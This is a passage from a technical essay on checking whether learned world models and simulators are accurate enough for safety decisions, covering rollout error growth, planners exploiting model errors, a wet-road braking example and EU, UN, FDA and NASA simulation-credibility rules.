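While training ReSim, Yang and colleagues found that when the added noise was light, the model could remove it by averaging neighbouring frames, without learning how things move. After they raised the share of heavily noised training examples from one half to two thirds, cars and scenery moved more consistently in the examples they show.

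In the best-known study of the problem, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi routes through Manhattan, without showing them a map. The next turn the transformers predicted was legal nearly 100% of the time, and they often found the shortest route. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the routes, it contained streets at impossible angles and flyovers that do not exist. The route-finding also broke down when the researchers forced the taxi to make detours.

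They used a variant of the game Connect Four to explain how a model can score nearly perfectly and still fail this way. Players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and a move is illegal only when its column is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. It can fail only when a column is full, which is also the only time the board affects which moves are legal. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) tests its models on the taxi routes for a similar reason. Whole routes expose broken connections that are hard to detect one turn at a time.

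At least one of the networks that Vafa and colleagues studied appears to have had a good street map and used it, although they had concluded that their networks were very far from having recovered one. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the most accurate network, which had learned from random walks through the city. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from this activity, with at least 90% accuracy, whether the taxi was there. They could also recover the exact set of legal turns for 99.4% of intersections. They then overwrote the taxi's internal position with an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test this way, the network's next turn was the one that led from the new position to the destination in at least one trial.

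The network failed because it lost track of the taxi's position. It stores more than 4,500 intersections in a small internal space, so their codes overlap. When the signal for the true position is weak and there is enough noise, the code for a wrong intersection can become the strongest, and the next turn may be illegal. Most of these errors do no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar codes, and the network can recover its position from its earlier estimates.

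The harmful errors come mainly from situations that were rare in training. Training rides started nine moves from the destination, while rides in one test typically started 32 moves away. States in which the taxi had made at least 60 moves and had at least 20 to go made up 0.1% of ordinary cases but 5.4% of the cases in this test, and the network made an illegal turn on 8.5% of the test's rides. In a harsher test, Beckmann and colleagues usually replaced the network's choice with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability, and the network made an illegal turn on 25.6% of rides.

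The disagreement affects how to repair the network. If the map were wrong, the network would have to relearn it. Since the map is good, strengthening the position signal or removing the noise may be enough. In one common type of failure, removing the noise cut the probability of an illegal turn by 80%. Under either explanation, approving the network because its next turn was legal 99% of the time would have been a mistake, and even an accurate map did not guarantee good navigation.

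It is also doubtful that video models learn physical laws. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues trained video generators on simulated moving and colliding shapes. In cases unlike the training data, the generators tended to imitate the nearest training example instead of applying the law of motion. Video models have improved a great deal since, but *World Models: A Comprehensive Survey* (2026) still concludes that they capture regularities associated with physics, such as objects falling downward, without enforcing physical laws. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) adds that when a model is given a written instruction that mentions a falling apple, it is unclear whether the apple in the video falls because of anything the model has learned about gravity.

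Benchmarks can hide shortcuts too. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a video one point for obeying each of five physical laws, chosen because video models often break them. One of the laws is that solid objects do not pass through each other. A video in which one car drives through another breaks the only one of these laws that matters for a collision test, but it could still score four out of five.

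Engineers can find a shortcut by breaking the usual link between the clue and the outcome. For example, they could test the braking model on dark dry roads and bright wet ones to see whether its errors rise sharply. Forced detours do the same for taxi routes because they disrupt the usual route patterns without changing the streets.

### Small errors grow along a rollout

How fast errors grow along a rollout depends on how sensitive the system is to its starting state. Let $L$ be the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two nearby states (the Lipschitz constant), and suppose that no single prediction is wrong by more than $e$. After one step, the error is at most $e$. In the second step, the old error grows to at most $Le$ and a new error of at most $e$ joins it. After $k$ steps the total is at most

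$$e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}) = e\,\frac{L^k - 1}{L - 1}$$

or simply $ke$ when $L = 1$. Asadi and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, derived a bound of this kind for models that predict probabilities, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it in a similar form. With $e = 0.01$, the largest possible errors are:

| Steps | $L = 0.8$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.2$ |
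|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.87 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 73 |

All three models are equally accurate over one step. When $L$ is below 1, old errors fade and the total error never exceeds $e/(1-L)$, which is 0.05 here. When $L$ is 1.2, the upper limit on the total error after 20 steps is more than nine times as large as when $L$ is 1. The actual total may be lower because errors can partly cancel out.

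This growth is especially troublesome in rare cases because $L$ varies between situations. In steady traffic, a car that is 10 cm further left than predicted will still be about 10 cm further left a moment later, and the driver may well correct it. At the limit of grip, a slightly higher speed can make the car spin instead of staying on the road. Rollouts tested mostly in steady traffic will look stable, but these tests don't show how quickly errors grow during a skid.

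The bound also requires $e$ to be the largest error, not the average, over all the states the rollout passes through. The rollout may drift into states that the training data never covered, where the next error is much larger than any measured in testing. In a collision, $L$ has no useful value. If two cars approach a post on paths a millimetre apart, one may hit it and stop while the other drives on, so no fixed factor limits how far their paths separate.

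Some errors appear suddenly during a rollout. In one of Hansen and Wang's Pong examples, the ball should leave play when a player scores, but the model predicts that it jumps back into play. Hansen and Wang found such errors mostly in states with little training data. These errors are also easy to miss when error is averaged over the whole image. *MEND* (2026) reports that hallucination affects only part of the scene and becomes more concentrated as it grows. If a pedestrian who fills 1% of the image vanishes from the prediction, the other 99% can still be perfect.

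Engineers can detect this cause by plotting error against the number of steps for each rollout separately. A curve that bends upward suggests the system is amplifying errors, and a jump suggests the model has predicted an event that didn't happen. If errors are small whenever the model starts from a measured state but large when it runs on its own predictions, the main problem is that errors grow along the rollout.

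### Planning favours the model's mistakes

Planning adds another source of error, because a planner searches for the action with the best predicted result, and a result can look best because the prediction is wrong. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the highest will be about 2.5 too high. With 10,000 plans, it will be about 3.9 too high. A more thorough search therefore makes the chosen plan look better without improving it. This is called model exploitation, and it happened to Ha and Schmidhuber's fireball-dodging agent.

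Aguilar Martín designed an experiment to isolate the effect. A simulated cart starts near the middle of a track and can accelerate left or right for 80 steps. It earns a small reward for staying far to the left, at position −6 or beyond, and about three times as much for staying far to the right, at position 12 or beyond. But a wall blocks the way to the right and stops any cart that reaches it. The world model is the same program as the real simulation with the wall left out. Its predictions are exactly right everywhere else, so the missing wall is the only model error that could affect the results.

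The planner takes only the first action of the best plan it finds, then plans again. The acceptance test compares the model with the real simulation on 40 runs in which the cart moves at random. The table shows the chance of a missed wall for walls at different distances from the start, calculated from how often random runs touch the wall.

| Position of the wall | Random runs that touch it | Chance that 40 random runs all miss it | Planner's runs that hit it | Planner's average reward |
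|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.7% | less than 0.001% | 100% | less than 0.001 |
| 4 | 13.5% | 0.3% | 100% | less than 0.001 |
| 6 | 4.4% | 17% | 100% | less than 0.001 |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% | 100% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% | 100% | 0.94 |

A planner with the correct model goes left and earns 17.77 on average. The planner whose model lacks the wall drives right in every run, hits the wall and stays there. At each step its model predicts that the cart will keep rolling towards the large reward, so it chooses the same useless plan again. (The 0.94 in the last row is there because the reward begins to rise slightly before position 12.) When the wall is far away, the random runs in the acceptance test rarely reach it, but the planner reaches it every time.

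A stricter test would not have helped. Aguilar Martín varied the permitted error from a billionth to 0.3, and the chance of catching the missing wall stayed the same, because the model has no error until the cart touches the wall. The acceptance test was poor at catching this error, which ruined the planner's result. It reliably rejected a model that doubled the drag on the cart everywhere, even though that error did not harm the result.

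In a further experiment, language models wrote the world model from a set of 40 random runs and a description that left out the wall. In 20 of 40 independent sets, the cart never touched the wall. Every world model written from those 20 sets lacked the wall, passed the acceptance test on the same runs and left the planner stuck. When the runs did include contact with an obstacle, the result depended on the obstacle's shape. With a wall for the cart or a stop for a pendulum, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and its smaller version wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. When the obstacle was a region in a plane, all 156 attempts failed, including some with a second family of models. So a model may fail to learn a rare event even from data that contain it.

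The experiments come from an August 2026 preprint on toy systems and use one setting for each planner. The large effect depends on how the planner searches. A second type of planner rarely searched far enough ahead to find the false reward, so the missing wall barely affected its performance, though Aguilar Martín notes that such a short search could miss real rewards too. He also withdraws the stronger claim that the misled planner does worse than random movement. The main result does not depend on this claim. On the cart, the misled planner's average over 100 runs was lower than that of random movement, but only because random movement occasionally reached the left-hand reward. The planner scored higher in 86 of the 100 runs.

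A world model made from a neural network may not be able to hide an error as neatly as a program with a missing line. Aguilar Martín proves that if the real system and the model both have a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$, a large error cannot be confined to an arbitrarily small region. Suppose the model is wrong by $\eta$ at one point. The error can shrink by at most $2L$ for each unit of distance from that point, so it is still larger than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ everywhere within a distance of

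$$\frac{\eta - \varepsilon}{2L}$$

The cart's missing wall causes an error of 4.2. With a tolerance of 0.01 and $L = 5.77$, the error would have to extend at least 0.36 in every direction. Aguilar Martín shows that, for models this smooth, the 40-run test would very probably catch an error of that size in the region that random runs cover well. But only 1.9% of the misled planner's queries fell there.

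The theorem offers little reassurance, for two reasons. It applies only if the real system is also smooth, and systems with walls or collisions are not. It also limits only how small the region can be in each direction, which is a weak guarantee when there are many variables. With the cart's three variables (position, speed and action), a region that spans a tenth of each variable's range fills a thousandth of the space. With 20 variables, it fills $10^{-20}$ of the space, and random tests would almost certainly miss it.

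Model exploitation shows up as a gap between the result the planner predicts and the result it gets, especially a gap that widens as the search becomes more thorough. Random tests may never reveal it, because they don't visit the states that the planner's search favors. Wang and colleagues make the general point that this search determines which parts of the model matter most. Some real trials should therefore let the planner choose the actions, under conditions where a failure is harmless. Forty random runs had a 91% chance of missing the wall at position 10, but a single run under the planner's control would have found it.

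## Deciding how accurate the model must be for its use

An engineer who knows where a model's errors come from still needs to know whether they are small enough for the decision the model will inform. Before anyone measures the model's accuracy, the assessors should therefore write down the decision, the quantity the model must predict, its operating range, the harm if the model is wrong, and the size of error that would change the decision.

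### A following distance for wet roads

Suppose a manufacturer wants to use a learned simulator to approve how closely its automated car follows other vehicles on wet roads. It could test whether the car, driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a wet road and 45 metres behind another vehicle, can stop in time if that vehicle brakes hard. Asking only whether the car is safe in rain would be too vague to test. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) includes track tests in which a lead vehicle brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² or more, so this example uses 6 m/s². The other numbers are invented.

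The quantity to predict is the gap that remains when both vehicles have stopped. Let $d$ be the following distance, $v$ the speed of both vehicles, $\tau$ the delay before the car brakes, $a$ the car's deceleration and $a_L$ the lead vehicle's. If the car brakes no harder than the lead vehicle, the gap shrinks until both are stationary, and what remains is

$$m = d + \frac{v^2}{2a_L} - v\tau - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

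With a delay of one second, this gives $m = 58.3 - 200/a$ metres. The simulator predicts that the car can brake at 4 m/s² in the wet, which leaves a gap of 8.3 metres. The gap falls to zero at $a = 3.43$, so overestimating the braking by 0.57 m/s² is enough to make the approval wrong. If the car really manages only 3 m/s², it hits the stationary vehicle at 7 m/s, or 25 km/h. Underestimating the braking causes no collision, though it may lead the manufacturer to choose a longer distance than it needs.

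The permitted error changes with speed. The table keeps the gap between the vehicles at 2.25 seconds (45 metres at 20 m/s) and the predicted deceleration at 4 m/s².

| Speed (m/s) | Following distance (m) | Deceleration the car needs (m/s²) | Overestimate that uses up the gap (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22.5 | 2.40 | 1.60 |
| 20 | 45 | 3.43 | 0.57 |
| 25 | 56 | 3.75 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 67.5 | 4.00 | 0 |

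At 30 m/s the car would stop with the bumpers touching even if the simulator were perfect. The table also makes high speeds look safer than they are, because tyres usually grip a wet road less well as speed rises. The manufacturer could limit the approval to 20 m/s or lengthen the following distance. Increasing the distance from 45 to 60 metres at 20 m/s would raise the permitted overestimate from 0.57 to 1.27 m/s², and may be much cheaper than building a better simulator.

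Other errors also reduce the 8.3-metre margin. If the car sometimes starts braking 0.2 seconds late, it travels 4 metres further, and the permitted overestimate drops to 0.32 m/s². If the accuracy requirement allows the simulator's error to use the whole margin, none is left for sensor errors, brake errors or late braking.

The requirement must also limit how often the simulator may exceed the permitted error. Suppose a lead vehicle brakes this hard on a wet road once every 100,000 km, and the manufacturer will tolerate one resulting collision per billion km. That allows one collision per 10,000 such stops, so if every excessive error causes a collision, the simulator may exceed the permitted error in at most 1 of every 10,000. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 independent measured stops, all within the limit.

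Even this is too weak if it covers wet stops as a whole. If standing water occurs in 1 wet stop in 10,000, the simulator can be wrong every time it occurs and still pass. The final requirement might therefore read:

> The simulator may support approval of a 45 m following distance at speeds up to 20 m/s, on asphalt with up to 2 mm of water and tyres with at least 3 mm of tread. For each combination of water depth and tyre wear, it may overestimate deceleration by more than 0.3 m/s² in at most 1 stop in 10,000.

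With ten combinations, the rule of three now requires about 300,000 measured stops. Hardly any manufacturer will carry out that many, so most will need either other evidence, such as a physical lower limit on grip for a given tyre and water depth, or a longer following distance. This is useful to know before spending money on the simulator. The approval also doesn't cover deeper water, so the car needs a way to detect it and slow down.

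### From the decision to the evidence

Engineers who design medical devices already use a similar procedure. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for judging the credibility of computational models of medical devices, in 2018. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extended its approach in its guidance *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). Pathmanathan (2024), an FDA scientist, explained the guidance in a webinar of the same title. It has nine steps:

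1. State the question of interest. It should be about the real world and not about the model, and "Is the device safe?" is too broad.
2. State the context of use, which is the model's role in answering the question, including what other evidence will help to answer it.
3. Assess the model risk, meaning the possibility that the model leads to a wrong decision and so to harm.
4. Choose the kinds of evidence to collect, such as bench tests or results from patients.
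5. Set a target for each kind of evidence according to the risk.
6. Explain in advance why the planned evidence would be sufficient.
7. Carry out the plan.
8. Judge whether the evidence actually obtained is sufficient.
9. Report on the model's credibility separately from the simulation results.

The wet-road example covers the first two steps and part of the third. For step 5, Pathmanathan gives three possible levels for a bench test: one sample, several samples but too few for statistical analysis, or enough samples for statistical analysis. Step 6 makes it harder to lower the standard after a disappointing result, but a manufacturer that misses its targets may still argue in step 8 that the results are adequate.

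In V&V 40, model risk combines model influence, which is how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how bad the result of a wrong decision could be. If the simulator is the only evidence for the 45 metres, its influence is high. If the manufacturer has also measured thousands of stops under the same conditions and uses the simulator only to fill small gaps between them, its influence is lower. The decision consequence is serious in both cases because people may die.

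It is easy to rate both too low. The FDA recommends that manufacturers consider how probable a harm is as well as how severe, so a rare hazard may get a low rating. That is reasonable if the probability comes from accident records, but circular if it comes from the simulator under assessment. Model influence can also be larger than it looks. If engineers use the simulator to choose which wet stops to try on the track, an error in the simulator can lead them to skip the stops that would have exposed it, which makes the track results less independent of the simulator than they appear.

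NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, also uses influence and consequence to determine which models need the closest scrutiny. Its first edition, from 2008, had analysts score a simulation from 0 to 4 on eight factors: verification, validation, the origin of the input data, the uncertainty of the results, the robustness of the results, the model's history of use, management of the simulation, and staff qualifications. These scores shouldn't be averaged, because a well-managed project with expert staff may still have no measurements from standing water.

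These frameworks help assessors decide how much evidence to demand, but they don't specify how much error to permit. By design, the FDA guidance sets no particular level of credibility. The 0.57 m/s² in the example came from the speeds, the delay and the following distance, so no general standard could have provided it.

### Checks that need equations

The FDA guidance covers models built from physical or other first principles. It excludes stand-alone machine-learning models, so it does not cover a world model on its own. For a hybrid, it covers only the first-principles parts. The developer of a learned surgery simulator could still follow the nine steps, and probably should, but could not claim that doing so meets the guidance.

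Several of the usual checks rely on equations that an engineer can read:

| Check | With a physics simulator | With a learned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Code verification | Compare the output with an exact solution of the equations | Check that the software runs the network correctly; there is usually no exact solution to compare it with |
| Calculation verification | Use smaller time steps and see whether the answer settles | Usually no equivalent, because the model learned to predict at a fixed time step |
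| Parameter uncertainty | Put a range on the friction coefficient and see how the result varies | No single weight represents friction; engineers can compare several separately trained models |
| Sensitivity analysis | Vary friction, mass, tyre wear and delay | Vary whatever inputs the model accepts, which may not include tyre wear |
| Validation | Compare predictions with measured stops | The same, but with more depending on it |

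The first two checks are especially important for conditions that nobody can test. If a program solves the equations of motion correctly at 20 and 25 m/s, an engineer has good reason to expect it to do so at 22 m/s. The equations may omit standing water, but the engineer can find that omission by reading them. With a learned model, flawless software is no evidence about the network's predictions in untested conditions. Wang and colleagues make a related distinction between physics simulators, which may have explicit assumptions about where they are valid, and learned simulators, which depend on assumptions about their data and how well they generalise.

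Zou (2026) argues in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that prediction and assurance are different engineering tasks. Prediction estimates what will happen, while assurance means building justified confidence that a system will remain acceptably safe, including when sensors degrade, conditions change or several rare events coincide. World models usually leave out what an assurance argument needs, such as operating assumptions, limits on uncertainty, safety constraints, and which conditions cause which effects.

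In Zou's example, a model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but an engineer needs to know how safety changes when visibility itself deteriorates. The two can differ if, say, the poor-visibility recordings come mostly from one dangerous road. Many world models predict the effects of deliberate changes, but only changes to their input actions. A model that takes steering and braking commands can predict what harder braking would do, but if tyre wear is not an input, it cannot predict what would happen to the same car on worn tyres.

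The essay reports no experiments and introduces a series that will propose York's own alternative, structural causal world models. It doesn't establish that the missing information has to be inside the model. The wet-road requirement states its assumptions about water and tread in ordinary sentences, and engineers can test those assumptions separately. But someone has to write them down, because the world model won't supply them.

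### What EU and UN rules ask of simulation evidence

EU law already regulates simulation evidence for fully automated vehicles. Regulation 2022/1426 applies to vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and to automated valet parking. It sets out how a manufacturer must show that its "virtual toolchain", the simulation tools behind its safety evidence, is credible.

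The manufacturer must describe the simulation's purpose, assumptions and known limitations, and justify the permitted difference between simulation and reality. It must also rate how critical each model is, based on the consequences for human safety and the influence of the simulated results. The resulting classes closely resemble NASA's. Some models need a full credibility assessment, some may need one at the assessor's discretion, and some don't need one. The manufacturer then verifies the toolchain, compares it with reality in scenarios that cover as much of the operating range as possible, and works out how uncertain the results are. It must add safety margins where the uncertainty requires them. It collects all of this in a "simulation handbook", and the approval authority may audit the handbook or carry out physical tests.

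The European Commission reasonably set no numerical tolerance, because a single legal limit of 0.5 m/s² would be needlessly strict for a car at 10 m/s and dangerous for one at 25 m/s. Without a set limit, however, the protection depends on whether the authority has the expertise to challenge the manufacturer's figure. The general safety standard is also open to interpretation, since it defines unreasonable risk as an "overall level of risk" higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A manufacturer might try to offset a higher risk on wet roads against a lower one on dry roads, unless the authority treats wet roads as a separate situation.

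The credibility rules apply to "any simulation model" and do not mention learned ones, so a learned simulator is allowed but must comply. Some provisions are easy to meet. For example, a model that involves chance must allow an exact repeat of a run, which developers of a generative model can usually arrange by saving its random starting values. Other provisions are harder to apply. The regulation defines a model parameter as a value that nobody can observe directly and that engineers must infer from data, which, read literally, includes every weight in a neural network. The manufacturer must describe the uncertainty of the critical parameters, but in a network with 350 million weights, like Hansen and Wang's, probably no single weight is critical.

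The regulation also suggests comparing different modelling approaches to estimate the uncertainty from modelling assumptions. A manufacturer could compare a learned simulator with a physics simulator or with separately trained networks. The physics simulator is usually the more informative comparison, because networks trained on the same dry-road data may all make similar wrong predictions about standing water.

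The hardest provision to satisfy requires the manufacturer to choose enough validation scenarios to show that the toolchain will perform the same way in untested conditions. With an established equation, an engineer can explain why results at two water depths support a prediction at a third, but a learned model's behaviour may change between those depths for no visible reason. An authority enforcing this provision strictly would probably have to limit a learned simulator to conditions close to those measured.

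*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 but left those on simulation credibility unchanged. It added requirements for automated valet parking, as a step towards approving such vehicles in unlimited numbers. Until then, the EU had capped fully automated vehicles at 1,500 registrations per type each year.

The UN rules are newer. On 24 June 2026, a UN vehicle-safety forum voted for two instruments on automated driving. The first is a global technical regulation, which countries carry over into their own rules. Canada, for example, is expected to update its standards in the coming years, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The second is a UN Regulation for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. A notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still calls this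 one a draft, although news reports described both as adopted. It will count as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object, so it is not yet in force as of October 2026.

Both instruments rely on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The drafts depend more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after release than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An explanatory proposal from April, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), says authorities may run confirmatory tests virtually, but these tests are expected to stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. The simulator's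 stated operating range could therefore limit what an authority may use it to confirm.

Manufacturers should not assume that the UN rules treat learned simulators exactly as the EU rules do. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*, two industry associations submitted a paper in December 2025 to clarify a "statement on use of artificial intelligence". The relevant wording is in the draft regulation itself, ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137. The accompanying guidance was also still a draft in spring 2026, with a revision due in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

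ISO/PAS 34506, an international specification published in October 2026, gives criteria for qualifying the virtual environments in which engineers test automated driving systems. It covers closed-loop tests, where the tested system's actions change what happens next. It does not cover validating individual simulation models (ISO, 2026), so a manufacturer would still have to show separately that its learned braking model is accurate on wet roads.

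### What the benchmarks leave out

Zhang and colleagues concluded in July 2026 that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for assessing a world model for safety-critical deployment. If they are right, a manufacturer can't reduce this work by choosing a model with a high benchmark score. They list the main benchmarks and what each measures, and the last column of the table applies their conclusion to the wet-road decision.

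| Benchmark | What it measures | What the wet-road decision also needs |
|---|---|---|
| VBench | Visual quality, match with the prompt, smoothness over time | Whether the scene obeys physical laws at all |
| VideoPhy and PhyGenBench | Physical common sense in generated videos | Errors in metres or m/s² |
| WorldScore | Control, quality and motion in generated worlds | Whether braking has the right effect on a given surface |
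| WorldModelBench | How well video models serve as world models, including whether they break basic physical laws | How large the errors are and how often they occur |
| WorldArena | Visual quality, and usefulness for training, testing and planning robot behaviour | Evidence about cars, tyres and water |
| LIBERO | How well robots complete simulated handling tasks | The accuracy of the simulator itself |

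Benchmarks have these gaps partly because their designers cannot know that one manufacturer needs braking errors below 0.3 m/s² on 2 mm of water. They measure qualities that matter to many users instead. Benchmarks can still rule models out. If cars pass through each other in a model's videos, nobody should use it to predict collisions. A high score is much weaker evidence that a model is suitable, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it can conceal poor physical reasoning or poor performance when conditions change.

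They recommend that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology develop shared evaluation methods, and that the agencies responsible for each sector define the relevant operating conditions. Until those methods mature, they want existing safety regimes to keep requiring rigorous field tests. They also want people other than the developer to choose the test conditions and run the tests. For instance, a public agency that buys a self-driving shuttle often has to use the vendor's simulator, because nobody else has the vehicle details it contains. If the vendor also chooses the conditions, the agency may not be able to tell a robust shuttle from one that performs well only in those conditions. The agency could instead specify the water depths, tyre wear and speeds, based on its own roads, before it sees any of the vendor's results.

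## Comparing the model with the real world

Once the assessors have written down the permitted error, engineers can test whether the model stays within it by running the same situations in the model and in reality and comparing the results. The comparison is more or less useful depending on choices they make before the first run, such as what to treat as the truth and which cases to include.

### Ground truth has errors too

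Ground truth means measurements of what really happened. A manufacturer that wants to check its wet-road simulator could get them in several ways:

| Source | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Track tests | Engineers set the speed, water depth and tyre wear, and can stage dangerous situations | Few surfaces, and other vehicles follow a script |
| Laboratory trials | Precise measurements of one part, such as a tyre on a wet drum | They leave out the rest of the car |
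| Logged operation | Real roads, weather and drivers | Few collisions, and the positions of other vehicles come from the car's own sensors |
| Reconstructed accidents | Real failures | Investigators estimate the speeds and positions afterwards |

Whichever source the manufacturer uses, it has to state how wrong the measurements themselves may be. Engineers can calculate a car's average deceleration from its speed $v$ when braking began and the distance $d$ it took to stop, as $a = v^2/2d$. The relative error in the result is at most about

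$$\frac{\Delta a}{a} \approx 2\,\frac{\Delta v}{v} + \frac{\Delta d}{d}$$

so an error in speed counts double. Suppose the track equipment measures a speed of 20 m/s and a stopping distance of 50 metres to within 1% each. The deceleration of 4 m/s² could then be wrong by 3%, or 0.12 m/s². The wet-road requirement allowed the simulator to overestimate braking by 0.3 m/s², so the engineers can be sure that a stop meets it only if the measured overestimate is at most 0.18 m/s².

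An investigator who estimates a car's speed from crash damage and tyre marks could easily be 10% out. That alone makes the deceleration uncertain by 20%, or 0.8 m/s², which is too much to check a limit of 0.3 m/s². The accident still proves that a car can crash in those conditions, and engineers should check that the model predicts a crash there too.

In robot experiments, a judge has to decide whether the robot in a generated video succeeded, and the judge can also be wrong. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge and found that it very rarely mistook a failure for a success. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) describes a similar check of an automatic judge on 48 real robot episodes, half of them failures. With only 24 failures, even a judge that classified every one correctly could still mistake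 up to 12% of failures for successes, at 95% confidence. When this judge's repeated answers tied, the researchers took the higher score, which does little harm when comparing video models but would be the wrong choice in a safety test.

### Test cases the model has never seen

A model can do well on its training data without having learned anything that carries over to new cases, so the test cases have to be separate from the training data. It is safer to hold out whole days, roads and vehicles. Dividing video clips between the training and test sets isn't enough, because two clips from the same wet afternoon share the road, the tyres, the light and the driver.

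*Ctrl-World* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained a robot world model on DROID, a public collection of 95,599 robot recordings from 564 scenes, or about 170 per scene. The researchers held out 2% of the recordings to measure the quality of the model's video. If they picked these at random, nearly every test clip came from a scene that also appears in the training data. To find out whether the model could evaluate robot policies, they built a new set-up and placed the cameras at random, which is a much better test of how the model handles unfamiliar scenes.

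Many world models start from a video generator trained on a huge collection of online video, and outsiders usually can't check whether a published test clip was in it. Recording new test clips after training ends ensures that they weren't. Engineers can also spoil a test set by using it too often. If they try twenty versions of a model and keep the one with the best score, some of that score is luck, so they should reserve a separate set of cases for testing only the final version.

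This comparison is harder for rare events, because engineers need the same few recordings for both training and testing. With six recordings of stops on standing water, they could train the model six times, leaving out a different recording each time and testing on it. Even then, they would learn little about how the model handles kinds of puddle that aren't in the recordings. If they can train the model only once, it is probably better to save most of the recordings for testing, because a model known to fail on standing water is safer than one that might fail there without the engineers knowing.

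### Matched pairs

A matched pair is a real run and a model run that start from the same state and receive the same actions. For a braking test, the engineers would match the speed, following distance, water depth, tyre wear and brake temperature. If the model has no input for tyre wear, they can't match it, but they should still record the real value so they can check later whether the errors depend on it. If chance affects the outcome, they need several real runs and several model runs.

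Unless simulated and real trials use matching cases, a difference in their results could come from the cases themselves. *WorldGym*, the revised version of the paper by Quevedo and colleagues, compares three robot policies on 17 tasks and takes its real success rates from another research group's published results. The model's success rates have a correlation of 0.78 with those real rates, according to Paper Notes' *WorldGym*, a web summary of the paper. The remaining disagreement may come partly from the model's errors and partly from differences between the two groups' trials, and nobody can separate the two causes.

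Matching also lets engineers count individual disagreements, which totals can hide. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared its world model's predictions with a physics simulator's results on 240 action sequences from four robot policies, covering 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty. The model overestimated the overall success rate by only 0.42 percentage points, or one success in 240, but the average error for a combination was 7.08 points. If each combination had ten sequences, the model predicted a total of nine too many successes across some combinations and eight too few across others. At least 17 predictions were therefore wrong, and possibly more, because opposite errors within a combination also cancel.

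### Why replaying a log proves less

Engineers can run the model's half of a pair by feeding the model the actions recorded in the real run, or by letting the tested system choose its actions from the model's output, which makes the test closed-loop. Replaying recorded actions measures prediction error cleanly because both halves have the same inputs, but it does not show what happens when the system reacts to one of the model's mistakes.

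A plain log replay is an even weaker test of driving software. Suppose a car once stopped safely behind a slow lorry, and engineers replay that log to test new software that brakes half a second later. The recorded camera images show the gap from the original drive, so the new software never receives images in which the lorry is too close. The other vehicles also repeat their recorded movements, so if the new software brakes harder than the old one did, the vehicle behind may drive straight through the car in the replay.

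A closed-loop test needs camera images from positions that the original car never occupied. One way to get them is to combine both kinds of simulator. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes OmniDreams, a learned model that generates the sensor images while the AlpaSim simulator handles the traffic and the physics. Engineers would have to validate both parts, because a wrong image could make the driving software brake late even when the physics is right.

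Recorded actions can also reveal whether the real attempt succeeded. A robot that has picked up a cup carries it to the shelf and opens its gripper, while a robot that missed the cup often reaches down again. A model given these movements may therefore predict the failure correctly even if it could not have done so without them. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) used this kind of replay. Its model received the first image and the recorded actions from six policies in 90 matched sessions each, and its predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones. This is a strong result over 540 real runs, but the recorded actions may account for some of it. In closed-loop tests, Guo and colleagues noticed that real robots tend to keep trying after a failed attempt, which their model sometimes did not reproduce.

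### Trajectories, distributions and outcomes

The most direct comparison is to plot the real and predicted values from one matched pair against time. The engineers should plot the quantity the decision depends on, here the gap between the vehicles. An average over a whole image hides local errors, so Quevedo and colleagues used software to find the robot's arm in each image and calculated the squared error for the arm alone. The same method works for the objects the robot handles. Their model closely reproduced the movements of real arms but had trouble reproducing their effects on objects.

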